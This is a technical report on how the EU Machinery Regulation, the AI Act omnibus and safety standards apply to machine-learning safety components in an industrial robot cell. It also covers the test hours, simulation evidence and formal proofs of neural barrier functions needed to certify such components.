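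According to IBF Solutions, the 2025 edition of ISO 10218 gained this status on 7 September 2026, but only under the old directive. The directive ends 135 days later, so the Commission has to list the standard again under the Regulation. The draft minutes of the European Commission's *10th meeting of the Commission Expert Group on Machinery* (2026) show that a review of about 670 existing standards against the new law was nearly complete in April. CECE's *Machinery Expert Group (MEG)*, a trade association's account of the meeting, reports that the Commission wants to carry over the vast majority of them.

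The Commission will add restrictions where a standard does not cover a new requirement, and the minutes give AI safety as an example. ISO 10218:2025 may well return with such a restriction because it does not appear to address machine learning. The integrator of the example cell could then rely on the standard for the light curtain's protective stop, but not for a learned critic that triggers the same stop.

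### The two entries on machine learning

For most machines, the manufacturer checks compliance itself and signs a declaration. Annex I of the Regulation lists the exceptions. The six categories in Part A always need a notified body, which is an independent organisation that a member state has authorised to assess products. The European Parliament's *Regulation on machinery products* (2023) describes them as categories with a higher risk factor. Four are mechanical, such as vehicle lifts and cartridge-operated tools. The other two concern machine learning:

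- Entry 5 covers safety components that ensure safety functions and have "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour" based on machine learning.
- Entry 6 covers machinery with embedded systems of that kind, if nobody has placed those systems on the market separately. The compulsory assessment then concerns only the embedded system.

The Regulation defines a safety component as a part that a company sells separately to fulfil a safety function, and the part may consist entirely of software. A critic that a software company sells to integrators could therefore fall under entry 5. If the arm's manufacturer trains the critic and delivers it inside the arm, entry 6 could apply. In that case, a notified body would examine the critic and the manufacturer would assess the rest of the arm.

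The manufacturer can choose between three procedures. In a type examination, the notified body examines the design, and the manufacturer then ensures that every unit matches it. Under full quality assurance, the body approves and supervises the manufacturer's quality system. In unit verification, the body examines an individual machine, which suits a cell that an integrator builds only once.

Neither entry applies unless the learned part ensures a safety function, which the Regulation defines broadly to include any function that serves a protective measure and whose failure could increase the risk. An uncredited critic that only slows the example arm early might meet this definition, because the risk rises a little when it fails. The manufacturer can argue that the critic is not a protective measure, because the risk assessment finds the cell safe enough without it. That argument would be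 much less convincing if the sales brochure advertised the critic as protection for workers.

A category belongs in Part A if it presents a serious potential risk and meets one of four conditions. These include a lack of harmonised standards and uncertainty about how to assess the risks of a new technology. *Sichere Maschinen* (2021), an article written while the law was still a proposal, describes that uncertainty. Designers often cannot explain a neural network's behaviour even afterwards, so a manufacturer would find it hard to assess the risk of relying on one to protect people from moving parts.

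### Whether a frozen network is "self-evolving"

The Regulation does not define "self-evolving". The term could cover only systems that keep learning after sale, or it could also include networks that changed during training and have stayed fixed since. The difference matters commercially because most machine learning systems in use do not learn after sale.

The wording favours the narrow reading. If training were enough, "self-evolving" would add almost nothing to "using machine learning approaches". The Regulation also requires manufacturers to consider hazards that may arise during a machine's life as an "intended evolution" of its self-evolving behaviour, which suggests that the evolution happens after sale. Its list of safety components has one entry for software that ensures safety functions, which a frozen network would fit, and a separate entry for self-evolving components.

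The purpose of Part A favours the broad reading, because a frozen network can be just as hard to explain as one that keeps learning, and harmonised standards for it are just as scarce. The recitals, which state the reasons for the law, might help, but the part of Recital 12 that IBF Solutions quotes, that artificial intelligence "raises new challenges in terms of product safety", applies to both kinds of network.

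Test houses disagree as well. Intertek (2025) argues that the Regulation applies to what a system can do, regardless of when it learned to do it, and lists reinforcement learning algorithms frozen after training among the affected systems. Intertek refers to expert interpretations without naming any, and its main argument is weak. It treats a fixed network's ability to respond to unfamiliar patterns as evolved behaviour, but responding to new inputs does not show that behaviour has evolved, since even a thermostat responds to new temperatures.

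TÜV AI.Lab's *Analyse zu KI-Anforderungen in der EU-Gesetzgebung und Auswirkungen eines Sektor-Exits* (2026) takes the opposite view, that the Regulation does not cover fully trained systems. TÜV AI.Lab is a joint venture of five German testing companies.

Both organisations have a stake in the answer. Intertek sells assessments, which the broad reading would make compulsory for more products. TÜV AI.Lab was arguing that the EU's AI Act should continue to apply to machinery, and that case is stronger if the Machinery Regulation does not cover frozen networks.

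The Commission's guide to the Regulation may eventually take a position. In late 2025, the Machinery Regulation Editorial Group (2025) had 41 experts working on AI-powered safety functions and software safety components, and planned three drafting teams. The group's *Status report following Editorial Group meeting on 09.04.2026* (2026) records that the subgroup's leader then wrote a base proposal because of the "wide variety of positions". According to IBF Solutions' *Guide to application of the Machinery Regulation (EU) 2023/1230*, the editors had still not agreed on the AI draft in October 2026, and the Commission released four chapters of its guide in November.

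The finished guide will not be binding either. The European Commission (2024) states in other guidance that only the EU's Court of Justice can give binding interpretations of Union law. The narrow reading fits the law's wording better, but a court could give more weight to the law's purpose.

For the example cell, the two readings lead to these results:

| Critic | Narrow reading | Broad reading |
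|---|---|---|
| Learns on site and can trigger the protective stop | Notified body compulsory | Notified body compulsory |
| Frozen, sold separately as a device that detects people | Notified body compulsory until harmonised standards cover all the requirements | Notified body compulsory |
| Frozen, built into the arm by its manufacturer | Manufacturer assesses it | Notified body compulsory |
| Has no safety function | Manufacturer assesses it | Manufacturer assesses it |

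The second row follows from Part B of Annex I, which includes logic units that ensure safety functions and devices that detect people. Manufacturers may assess these products without a notified body only if they follow harmonised standards that cover every relevant requirement. No such standard for AI exists yet under the Regulation, so even a frozen detection network must be assessed by a notified body if it is sold separately.

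The dispute therefore matters most for the third row, since Annex I does not list industrial robots as such. A manufacturer who follows the narrow reading saves the cost of an outside assessment, but if an authority later adopts the broad reading, every arm already sold will have gone through the wrong procedure. A manufacturer with a large production run would probably do better to involve a notified body from the start.

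### What the Regulation requires of a machine that keeps learning

A safety critic that learns on site must meet two requirements in addition to an outside assessment. The manufacturer must set the limits of the safety functions in the risk assessment, and the control system must prevent any change to settings or rules that could lead to a hazardous situation, including changes the machine makes while learning. The critic's weights almost certainly count as settings or rules.

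The Regulation is less strict than the table in ISO/IEC TR 5469, which does not allow a safety function to learn during operation. The Regulation permits such learning if no possible update can make the machine dangerous. It is hard to see how a manufacturer could show this for the future weights of a large network. It would be easier if a fixed rule guaranteed a stop by the latest permissible moment and the critic could only make the stop happen earlier. The fixed rule would then provide the protection, and learning could at worst make the arm stop too often.

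The Regulation also requires the machine to log each version of safety software uploaded after sale and keep the entry for five years. If a new set of weights every night counts as an upload, the log will eventually hold about 1,800 versions. Machines with self-evolving behaviour and varying levels of autonomy must also record data on their software's safety-related decisions and keep it for a year. In the example cell, this might include the critic's score and the camera images behind it each time the arm stopped or failed to stop. Such records would help investigators after an accident, but they do not show in advance that the critic is safe.

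Some of these duties also apply to the arm's task controller, which keeps learning but has no safety function. The control system must not cause the machine to act outside its defined task and movement space, and somebody must be able to correct the machine at any time. A certified position limit can enforce the movement space no matter how the controller changes. The task is harder to enforce, because an encoder can detect that the gripper has left its zone but not that the arm has started throwing parts onto the bench instead of placing them there.

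According to IBF Solutions, four chapters of the Commission's guide are already available, and the one on control systems deals with outside influences and software logs. That chapter does not cover the rule on changes during learning, so manufacturers still have to interpret that rule themselves.

### The AI Act and American law

The EU's AI Act sets requirements for "high-risk" AI systems, which include some safety components. A learned safety component in a machine was due to come under both the AI Act and the Machinery Regulation, but Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, known as the AI omnibus, changed this when it entered into force on 27 July 2026. The AI Act still determines which AI systems in machinery are high-risk, but most of its requirements no longer apply to them directly. Instead, the Commission must add corresponding requirements to the Machinery Regulation, and these must apply by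 2 August 2028.

EUROGIP, a French organisation that follows occupational risks in Europe, concludes in *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026) that a manufacturer should in principle avoid a second, separate assessment. The requirements will remain, but their practical effect depends on what the Commission writes.

TÜV AI.Lab had warned that removing product sectors from the AI Act would leave AI unregulated there for five to ten years. The law that followed moved only machinery and set a deadline, so the Machinery Regulation will apply for about 18 months before the new AI requirements do. During that time, notified bodies must assess learned components against general rules such as those on control systems. Manufacturers may also use harmonised standards for the AI Act to show compliance with the corresponding machinery requirements. The first of these, which the Commission listed in October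 2026, covers quality management, so manufacturers can use it to show that they control their data and documents, but not that a network recognises a kneeling worker.

The omnibus also changed the AI Act's definition of a safety component. The new definition covers AI whose purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to people or property, and AI whose failure would endanger them. AI that serves only convenience or performance is not a safety component unless its failure would endanger health and safety. The task controller in the example cell has no protective purpose, but it could still become a safety component if the cell lacked a certified stop and certified limits on speed and position. These protections let the manufacturer argue that a bad decision by the controller does not endanger the worker.

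The dispute over "self-evolving" also affects which products are high-risk under the AI Act, because that category depends partly on whether the law requires a third-party assessment. On the narrow reading, the manufacturer of an arm with a frozen built-in critic assesses it without a third party, so the critic would apparently not be high-risk. The additional requirements of 2028 might then not apply to the critic, even though it can stop the arm. That would be odd for a law meant to keep protection consistent, and it gives the Commission a reason to clarify the term before the deadline.

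In the United States, the robot standard is ANSI/A3 R15.06-2025, the voluntary national version of ISO 10218. Federal workplace law places the main duty on the employer, who must keep the workplace free of recognised hazards likely to cause death or serious injury. After an accident, inspectors can use a published standard as evidence that the industry recognised a hazard and knew how to reduce it. Federal law has no equivalent of the Part A procedure, so an American integrator can put a learned safety component into service without involving a notified body, but if the component failed, the employer would still have to defend the choice to rely on it.

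### What a certificate for a learned component would have to cover

Neither Intertek nor TÜV AI.Lab gives an example of a certified learned component in the safety path of a machine, but neither set out to survey the market, so such a certificate may exist. If a manufacturer claims to have one, a buyer has to find out which function it covers, at what level, and whether that level depends on the learned part.

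Suppose a company advertises a camera with AI as certified to PL d, and the integrator wants to use it in the example cell. The certificate could describe any of these designs:

| Role of the network | What the PL d rating depends on |
|---|---|
| Labels objects on a screen, while a conventional depth measurement triggers the stop | The depth measurement |
| Can trigger an additional stop, but cannot block the conventional one | The depth measurement |
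| Cancels the conventional stop when it classes an object as a box | The depth measurement and the network |
| Decides alone whether to stop | The network |

We can check whether a design's safety claim depends on the network by assuming that the network always gives the worst possible output. In the first two designs, the arm still stops when a person enters the zone, so the claim does not depend on the network. In the third, the network can class a worker as a box and let the arm continue, so a certificate that covered only the camera and the depth measurement would not justify PL d.

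The third design is commercially attractive because it avoids unnecessary stops, but it requires the network to be very accurate. If a worker enters the zone 20 times an hour and the network mistakes the worker for a box once in 1,000 entries, the stop fails 0.02 times an hour, which is 20,000 times the maximum rate allowed under PL d.

Type-examination certificates issued under the old directive remain valid until they expire, but the European Commission expects products to meet any new requirements that apply to them. A manufacturer can obtain a supplementary certificate limited to AI safety, cybersecurity or both. If a sensor contains a learned safety function, an older certificate may still cover its electronics and conventional detection, but the network needs the supplement. If the manufacturer has since retrained the network, the buyer should also check that the certificate lists the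 version in the delivered product.

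## How many hours of evidence a learned constraint would need

A manufacturer who cannot explain why a network stops the arm could try to certify it from its operating record, without interpreting its weights. The manufacturer would run the network in many cells, count the hours without a dangerous failure, and use the total to support a failure rate, as is done with switching tests for a contactor. PL d allows at most one dangerous failure per million hours, which requires a long test, but one that a large manufacturer could complete. The conditions for using the result are harder to meet, especially for a network that keeps changing.

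### From a failure rate to a test time

Suppose that dangerous failures occur independently at a constant rate of λ per hour. The probability of seeing none in T hours is then e^(−λT). If the true rate were as high as some limit λ₀, a clean test of T hours would be a piece of luck with probability e^(−λ₀T). An assessor who wants confidence C that the rate is below λ₀ has to make that luck no more likely than 1 − C, which gives

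T = −ln(1 − C) / λ₀.

The factor −ln(1 − confidence) is 3.0 at 95% confidence and 4.6 at 99%. The last column of the table assumes that each cell runs 6,000 hours a year.

| Claim | Rate per hour | Clean hours at 95% | Clean hours at 99% | Years of work for one cell at 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top of SIL 1 | 10⁻⁵ | 300,000 | 460,000 | 50 |
| Top of PL d and SIL 2 | 10⁻⁶ | 3 million | 4.6 million | 500 |
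| Top of PL e and SIL 3 | 10⁻⁷ | 30 million | 46 million | 5,000 |

For PL d, 500 cells could finish the test in a year. The light curtain would protect the workers in the meantime, and the network would only record when it would have stopped the arm.

A network with a true failure rate of 5 × 10⁻⁷ per hour is twice as good as PL d requires, but it has only a 22% chance of passing a 3-million-hour test that allows no failures. A test planned to allow one failure would need about 4.7 million hours. The network also can't use the whole allowed failure rate, because the sensors and contactors in the same chain fail too. *On Safety Assessment of Artificial Intelligence* proposes counting a network's errors towards the allowed rate of dangerous random failures. If the network gets half of that rate, the test with no failures would need 6 million hours instead of 3 million.

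### What IEC 61508 asks of an operating record

Annex D of IEC 61508-7 gives the operating history that existing software needs for each SIL. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* (Daniels and Tudor, 2022) reproduces its table, which requires 30 million failure-free hours for SIL 2 at 95% confidence. This is ten times the figure above because it corresponds to the bottom of the SIL 2 band instead of the top. The annex is only informative, so an assessor might accept the smaller number, but the larger one leaves some of the allowed failure rate for the rest of the chain. IEC TS 61508-3-1, a technical specification from 2016, covers proven-in-use claims only for SIL 1 and SIL 2, so it cannot support a claim to PL e.

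The formula also depends on conditions that Ladkin and Littlewood (2015), in *Practical Statistical Evaluation of Critical Software*, set out in detail. A frozen critic that scores camera images would meet some of them better than others:

| Condition | A frozen critic in the example cell |
|---|---|
| Future inputs have the same distribution as the recorded ones | Doubtful if a new cell has different lighting, clothing or work |
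| Someone detects every failure | Possible where the light curtain reveals a worker the critic missed |
| The output depends only on the current input | Plausible if the critic scores one image at a time |
| The likelihood of failure stays constant | Doubtful as seasons, products and staff change |

Ladkin and Littlewood insist that the input distribution be identical, since a single new input may cause a failure. They also describe a developer who assured assessors that a program did not depend on satellite navigation signals. The assessors switched on a jammer, and the program soon stopped working as intended. Such hidden dependencies are hard to rule out when the input is a camera image, and according to the 2016 specification, analogue input data can make a proven-in-use claim difficult to demonstrate.

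Daniels and Tudor reject most such statistics for software. One of their examples is a program that mishandles 29 February. If it starts on 1 March 2016, it will run for 35,040 hours without a failure before failing on 29 February 2020. Ladkin (2022), in *Evaluating Software Execution as a Bernoulli Process*, replies that their examples violate the statistical model's conditions and so do not count against its proper use. Ladkin is right about the mathematics, but an engineer may not discover that a condition is violated until the failure occurs. For example, a critic that had worked under skylights from April to September would have about 3,000 hours without a failure, but little data from dark conditions.

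Conventional safety software rarely has to pass this test either. IEC 61508-3 recommends probabilistic testing, but Ladkin and Littlewood know of very few cases in which anyone has shown that the software in a safety function meets its required reliability. Assessors accept evidence from the development process instead. A large neural network lacks much of that evidence, so they have to rely more on its operating record.

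### Retraining restarts the count

According to Daniels and Tudor, any change to the software restarts the test unless somebody can justify keeping the earlier data. A programmer who corrects the spelling of an error message may be able to justify keeping it. Retraining can alter every weight in a network, and nobody can tell from the new weights alone which of the earlier test hours still apply.

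If the example arm learns every night, each version runs for about 16 hours before it is replaced. Sixteen hours without a dangerous failure are only enough to claim, with 95% confidence, that the rate is below 0.18 dangerous failures per hour, or one every five and a half hours. Ten years on this schedule would not improve that figure for the current version, because the earlier hours were run by different versions.

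A shared, frozen version accumulates hours much faster. A fleet of 10,000 cells would collect 3 million hours in about 18 days. A fleet of 2,000 cells would need three months, so a manufacturer that released a new version every quarter would finish testing each one just as its replacement arrived. A small manufacturer with 50 cells would need ten years per version.

### The case against testing

In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), Butler and Finelli considered an aircraft system allowed a 10⁻⁹ probability of failure during a ten-hour flight, which implies a mean time to failure of 10¹⁰ hours. Waiting for one failure would take over a million years with one copy on test, and 114 years with 10,000 copies.

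PL d is about 10,000 times less demanding. It falls within the range Butler and Finelli call moderate reliability, 10⁻³ to 10⁻⁷ failures per hour, so their conclusion of infeasibility does not apply to the example arm's protective stop. PL e starts at 10⁻⁷ per hour, the same threshold as their "ultrareliability" range.

Butler and Finelli also examined reliability growth models, which predict a program's failure rate from how quickly testers find and remove its faults. In one program from an earlier experiment, the probability of failure per input fell from 0.98 to 0.0008 as testers removed six faults. Butler and Finelli fitted a straight line to the logarithms of these values and extended it to the aircraft target. They estimated that testers would have to remove 23 faults to reach the target, and that the last would take about 340,000 years to appear.

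If the same line held, reaching PL d at ten decisions a second would mean removing 17 faults. The last would take about 70 years to find, or 610,000 hours, a fifth of the 3 million hours in the direct test. But this saving depends on a line through six points holding for another eleven faults. The trend would be even less certain for a network retrained after each failure, since retraining can introduce new errors while removing old ones.

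Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, found diminishing returns in test data from a command and control system. After 40 failures, total test time was 22 times the estimated mean time to the next failure, and after 130 failures it was 70 times. Testers tend to find frequent faults early, and each later fault takes longer to find, while fixing it improves the program less.

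Littlewood and Strigini then asked what an observer should believe after a test without any failures. If the observer has no prior opinion about the failure rate, the probability that the system survives another t hours after t₀ clean hours is

R(t) = t₀ / (t₀ + t).

When t equals t₀, this probability is one half. After 3 million clean hours in 500 cells, the chance of at least one dangerous failure in the following year would therefore be 50%. This is consistent with the formula for test time. With the same prior, the observer would also be 95% confident that the rate was below 10⁻⁶ per hour, and a rate at that limit would produce three failures a year on average in those cells.

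Accelerated tests can shorten the calendar time. Butler and Finelli show that a system needs far fewer tests if it receives few inputs per hour. At 0.1 seconds per test, testing to their aircraft target would take more than a million years for a system with ten inputs a second, but 32 years for one with a single input an hour.

The protective stop resembles the slower system if we count each entry into the danger zone as one input. At 20 entries an hour, 3 million hours contain 60 million entries. Twelve test rigs, each staging an entry every six seconds, could produce that many in about a year of continuous running. The staged entries would have to include kneeling, leaning and carrying in the same proportions as real work, and someone would have to check every output. Using mannequins would make this affordable, but a network may respond differently to a mannequin than to a person.

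### Prior evidence and channels that may be perfect

An observer who already has good reasons to trust a system needs fewer hours of testing. Bayesian methods combine this prior belief with the test results, but the conclusion can easily depend mostly on the prior. Littlewood and Strigini give the example of a system that needs a median time to failure of a million hours but can be tested for only 1,000. To conclude that the system meets this requirement, the observer must have almost believed it did before testing began.

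Success with earlier products justifies only a modest prior. If a development method has succeeded n times out of n and the observer had no earlier opinion of it, the expected probability of another success is (n + 1) / (n + 2). After eight good networks in a row, there is therefore still a one in ten chance that the ninth misses its target. *Undependable dependability claims, and the regulators' plight* (Strigini, 2025) adds that expensive analyses claiming very improbable accidents are "so often wrong", which is a reason not to accept a strong prior just because it was expensive to produce.

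A more promising kind of prior is the probability that a system has no dangerous faults. Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, point out that careful development is evidence that a system has no such faults, but does not directly support any particular failure rate above zero. Suppose an assessor is 90% sure that a small network has no dangerous fault, and knows nothing else about its failure rate. After any period without failures, the chance of a failure in a further period of the same length is at most 2.6%, compared with 50% for the observer without a prior opinion. If the assessor is only 50% sure, the limit is 17%.

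For the small three-input network described earlier, 90% might be reasonable, and a mathematical proof over its whole input range could justify a higher figure. For a camera-based critic, even 90% would be hard to defend. Most of the learned constraints tested on hardware failed within hours, so the assessor can be nearly certain that a similar one is imperfect.

The same idea can help when either of two channels can stop the arm. Engineers usually can't multiply the failure probabilities of the two channels, because an input that is difficult for one is often difficult for the other. But whether a channel contains a fault does not vary from one input to the next. *Developing Confidence in Certain Architectures Through Practical Statistical Reasoning* describes an analysis of such designs by Littlewood and the computer scientist John Rushby. Their analysis lets an engineer multiply one channel's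 failure probability by the probability that the other is imperfect.

Suppose the critic misses one entry in 1,000, and a simple second channel has a 1% chance of containing a dangerous fault. The probability that both fail is 10⁻⁵ per entry, or 2 × 10⁻⁴ per hour at 20 entries an hour, which is 200 times the PL d limit. To meet the limit, the chance of a fault in the second channel would have to be no more than 1 in 20,000, and an assessor who was that confident in the second channel would have little need for the critic.

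### What simulated hours can replace

A thousand computers, each simulating the cell at 100 times real speed, would collect 30 million hours in under two weeks. Littlewood and Strigini noted in 2011 that cheap computing had made very long simulated tests feasible. The main limit is then how far the test equipment and the program that judges whether each result is correct can be trusted.

The objection to counting simulated hours is easy to put in a formula. Let δ be the rate of real dangerous failures that the simulator does not reproduce. Then

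λ_real ≤ λ_sim + δ.

More simulation reduces the uncertainty in λ_sim but not in δ. If the only evidence about δ is the absence of unexpected failures in real cells, the earlier formula applies again. Showing that δ is below 10⁻⁷ per hour then takes 30 million real hours, as many as the simulation was supposed to replace.

A conservative simulator avoids this if it is at least as dangerous as reality in every respect, because δ is then zero. An engineer can arrange this for braking, for example by setting the simulated deceleration to 1.8 metres per second squared when the real arm manages 2.0. But nobody can say which simulated lighting is the worst case for images, because making them darker may help a network that has trouble with glare.

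Rare-event sampling reduces the number of simulated hours needed. If workers kneel in one entry out of 10,000, the tester can make them kneel in half the simulated entries and give each resulting failure a weight of 1/5,000. If workers actually kneel ten times as often, the estimated rate of these failures will be ten times too low. The tester can correct that proportion by watching real cells for a few weeks, without waiting for an accident. But a situation missing from the simulator has a weight of zero under any sampling method, so it still belongs to δ.

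Engineers can also test the simulator on a few physical quantities, such as stopping distance, instead of on the failure rate. If 59 measured stops are all shorter than 0.25 metres, the engineer can be 95% confident that at least 95% of stops are. Showing with the same confidence that at most one stop in a million is longer would take 3 million such measurements. Engineers can avoid much of that testing because friction linings usually wear gradually, so a margin and regular brake tests can cover the stops nobody measured.

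This works well for a constraint whose inputs are distance, speed and payload from certified sensors, because δ then comes mainly from the brakes and the response time. For a critic that works from images, δ also includes every way a real scene can differ from a simulated one. The objection to simulated hours still applies there, because no short list of measurements can cover all those differences.

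*Towards Certified Sim-to-Real Transfer via Stochastic Simulation-Gap Functions* (2026) bounds the simulator's error in each state variable over the whole state space. Each bound holds with a stated confidence, and the chances of error add up across variables. If the bound for each of six joints has a 1% chance of being wrong, all six hold with at least 94% confidence. These bounds could help validate a model of the arm's motion, but a chance of up to 6% that at least one is wrong is far too large to neglect next to a rate of 10⁻⁷ per hour.

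### TR 5469 on virtual and physical testing

The Bureau of Indian Standards text of TR 5469 encourages simulation because it can cover scenarios that would be dangerous or too expensive to stage and can inject several faults at once. Simulation also gives the tester the true position of every object, which real measurements only approximate. Developers have to assess the risk from the simulator's inaccuracies and support its output with evidence, such as a comparison with real results.

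Before developers use a set of simulation tools to approve a system, they have to validate the tools on four points:

- Fitness for purpose: do the tools model the conditions that matter in this cell?
- Capability: can the tests reveal the faults in question, and how closely do they have to match reality?
- Correctness: is the simulator's code free of errors and unrealistic behaviour?
- Accuracy: do simulated sensors, motors and surroundings reproduce real measurements, both separately and together?

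Physical tests complement simulation by revealing effects that are difficult to model, such as hardware delays in feedback loops. TR 5469 recommends repeating the final on-site test of a stopping function several times to show statistically that the relevant values stay within limits. For a function that detects people, it calls for a large test database whose size follows from the target failure rate and the confidence interval. The 60 million entries calculated above give a rough idea of that size for PL d.

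TR 5469 gives no rate for converting simulated hours into real hours. It also states that statistical evaluation gives "no hard upper bound for error rate", only a confidence interval that depends on the test data resembling the data in use. A manufacturer can therefore include simulated results in the safety case, but has to justify separately how much they should count.

### Bounds that combine simulated and real trials

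Several recent methods avoid this argument by using the simulator to guide the statistics without counting its results as evidence. Chen and Weng (2026), in *Betting for Sim-to-Real Performance Certificates*, treat the test as a series of bets. For every candidate value of the robot's true failure probability, a program starts with one unit of imaginary money and, before each real trial, bets against that value. The program uses a bank of simulators to help choose its bets, giving more weight to those whose predictions come true. It rejects a candidate value when the money for that value reaches 20 units. The correct value has at most a 5% chance of being rejected, however bad the simulators are.

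In synthetic examples and real robot tests, the method narrowed the 95% interval by an average of 51.6% compared with other methods, and by 32.26% when there were 30 or fewer real trials. A narrower interval helps determine whether a gripper succeeds 80% or 90% of the time.

A betting-based test does not reduce the number of trials needed to rule out rare failures. Each trial without a failure multiplies the money bet against a failure probability μ by at most 1 / (1 − μ). After n clean trials, the money has grown by a factor of at most (1 − μ)⁻ⁿ, so rejecting a small μ at 95% confidence takes at least about ln(20) / μ trials, or 3.0 / μ, which is the same formula as for test time. Even with a perfect simulator, thirty clean trials can't bring the upper limit on the failure probability below 9.5%. If each trial lasted an hour, that limit would be about 95,000 times the PL d limit.

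Other methods use the simulator more directly. *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators* (2025) runs some trials both in simulation and on the robot, uses the differences to correct a much larger set of simulated trials, and calculates a confidence interval for real performance. The correction comes from the paired real trials, and a few dozen pairs may contain no example of a one-in-a-million error. Chen and Weng also discuss a method that assumes a maximum gap between simulation and reality. Its bound is valid only if the real gap is no larger than the assumed one, and assuming a larger gap makes the bound wider.

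*Probably Safe Sim-to-Real Transfer with Lifetime Validity* (Tangri and Calliess, 2026) addresses retraining. Its method, Dejavu, trains a new controller in simulation and then freezes it. A test uses real runs of the old controller to estimate how the new one would have performed, giving more weight to runs in which the old controller took actions that the new one would be likely to take. The new controller goes into service only if an upper bound on its expected cost, for instance a penalty for unsafe motion, is below a fixed limit. A poor simulator tends to produce controllers that need more real data to pass, but it does not weaken the guarantee.

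Dejavu lets data from an old version count towards its successor, which the usual restart rule does not allow. The old controller must, at least occasionally, take every action the new one might take, so it has to act partly at random. Random actions are a problem near a worker, particularly if the new controller would move closer than the old one ever did.

The method also limits the chance that any controller in an unlimited series of updates is unsafe. In its simplest form, it divides a total error allowance α so that update number k, counting from zero, receives α / ((k + 1)(k + 2)). With a total of 5%, the first update gets 2.5% and the hundredth about 0.0005%. By the formula for test time at the PL d limit, the first update would need 3.7 million hours without a dangerous failure, and the hundredth 12.2 million. Dejavu saves some of this test time by passing unused allowance on to later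 tests. But Tangri and Calliess evaluated it on three benchmarks with deliberately inaccurate simulators, and their guarantee limits an expected cost, whereas PL d limits the frequency of dangerous failures per hour.

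## Proving a learned barrier function correct

A formal proof covers every state in a mathematical model, however rare, so it doesn't depend on counting hours of testing. It can apply to a trained network as well as to a formula. The engineer fixes the network's weights and gives the network to a program called a verifier. The verifier either proves that the required properties hold everywhere, finds a state where one fails, or runs out of time.

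### Three properties and a small example

For a barrier function h, the properties are:

- h is negative in every unsafe state.
- h is at least zero in every permitted starting state.
- Wherever h is at least zero, some available command satisfies the barrier condition.

Without the last property, the filter could reach a state with no acceptable command left. *Set-Based Training of Neural Barrier Certificates for Safety Verification of Dynamical Systems* (Kranzlmüller, Koller and colleagues, 2026) proves a simpler version of this property for systems with no command to choose, where the state only has to move inwards whenever it is at the edge of the safe set.

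Suppose the example arm moves at speed v towards a fixed obstacle at distance d and can brake at up to 2.5 metres per second squared. The exact braking rule is h = d − v²/5. A very small network has learned to approximate the curve with two straight lines:

h = d − 0.1v − 0.2 × max(0, v − 0.5).

The last term is a ReLU, a network unit that leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. At every speed up to 1 metre per second, the network requires at least as much distance as the exact rule, so it looks cautious.

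The unsafe states are those with d below zero, and h is negative in all of them. The arm starts from standstill at least 10 centimetres away, where h is at least 0.10. The barrier condition takes more work. With α = 2 per second and full braking, it becomes

−v + 2.5s + 2h ≥ 0,

where s is how steeply the network's required distance rises with speed (0.1 below 0.5 metres per second and 0.3 above).

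The verifier divides the range of distances and speeds into boxes. On each box it calculates bounds on h and s, then combines the worst-case bounds. If the result is at least zero, the condition holds for every state in the box. If h is negative throughout, the box lies outside the claimed safe set and the verifier can skip it. It splits any box it cannot decide and repeats the check on the parts.

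| Distance (m) | Speed (m/s) | Bounds on h | Lowest value of the left-hand side | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.40 to 1.00 | 0 to 0.50 | 0.35 to 1.00 | 0.45 | Proved |
| 0 to 0.02 | 0.25 to 0.50 | −0.05 to −0.005 | Not needed | Skipped |
| 0.02 to 0.10 | 0.25 to 0.50 | −0.03 to 0.075 | −0.31 | Undecided, so split |
| 0.045 | 0.45 | 0 | −0.20 | Counterexample |

In the last row, the margin is already zero and still falls at 0.20 metres per second under full braking, so the network is not a valid barrier function, even though the arm would stop 4.5 millimetres short of the obstacle. The proof fails because braking takes the arm out of the set that the network classifies as safe, and the barrier condition gives no guarantee outside that set. A barrier function can require more distance than the exact rule and still be invalid.

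The training program adds the counterexample to its data and adjusts the network. For the condition to hold at the edge of the safe set, each line's slope has to be at least the highest speed on that line divided by the deceleration, which gives 0.2 and 0.4:

h = d − 0.2v − 0.2 × max(0, v − 0.5).

This version passes, but it requires 0.30 metres at 1 metre per second, where the exact rule requires 0.20. A network with more units could reduce the difference. For a moving worker, the engineer would also have to define the unsafe states differently. No command to the arm can prevent a person from walking into it while it is stationary, so the proof could only rule out contact with a moving arm.

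### Verifiers for larger networks

*Scalable Verification of Neural Control Barrier Functions Using Linear Bound Propagation* (Vertovec, Mathiesen and colleagues, 2025) uses the same procedure with triangles and their higher-dimensional equivalents instead of boxes. The verifier carries two linear functions through the network, a lower and an upper bound on its output. It bounds the gradient in a similar way, and replaces the equations of motion with a linear approximation and a bound on its error. Regions where h or the barrier condition is close to zero need the most splitting.

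*Hyperlyve* (Yarbrough, Wayment and colleagues, 2026) uses the fact that a ReLU network consists of linear pieces. The small network above has two, which meet at 0.5 metres per second. The gradient is constant within each piece, so only the equations of motion are still nonlinear. The verifier lists the pieces and checks them in parallel.

One study verified Lyapunov functions, which prove that a system settles at a target point. Barrier functions instead prove that a system avoids unsafe states, but the checks are similar. During training for a two-joint arm, an early candidate failed in 545 pieces of the state space and a later one in a single piece, which random testing could easily miss. The study's verifier found that last fault in 13 seconds. Of two leading verifiers run on a powerful graphics processor, one took 53 minutes and the other had not found it after an hour.

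Kranzlmüller and colleagues calculate the training loss from bounds over whole sets of states instead of from sampled points, so a loss of zero proves that the barrier function is correct.

### The largest systems verified so far

| Work | What it proves | States | Hidden units per layer | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vertovec and colleagues | Control barrier functions | 2 to 4 | 64, 64 in the slowest case | Up to 36 minutes, proof only |
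| Kranzlmüller and colleagues | Barrier certificate without a control input | 9 | About 10 or fewer | 1.1 seconds, with training |
| Yarbrough and colleagues, two-joint arm | Lyapunov function | 4 | 14, 14, 14 | 143 seconds for the proof, 53 minutes with training |
| Yarbrough and colleagues, epidemic model | Lyapunov function | 10 | 8, 8, 8 | 77 seconds, with training |

None of these tests used a physical robot. The proof for the two-joint arm also covers only joint angles within 22.5 degrees of one posture and joint speeds of up to 22.5 degrees per second. Wei, Krishnamurthy and Khorrami (2026) say in *Learning Robust Control Lyapunov Functions through Lipschitz Neural Networks* that allowing for disturbances makes both training and proof harder. They tried it in simulation on six systems, including a SCARA arm, a type common in assembly work.

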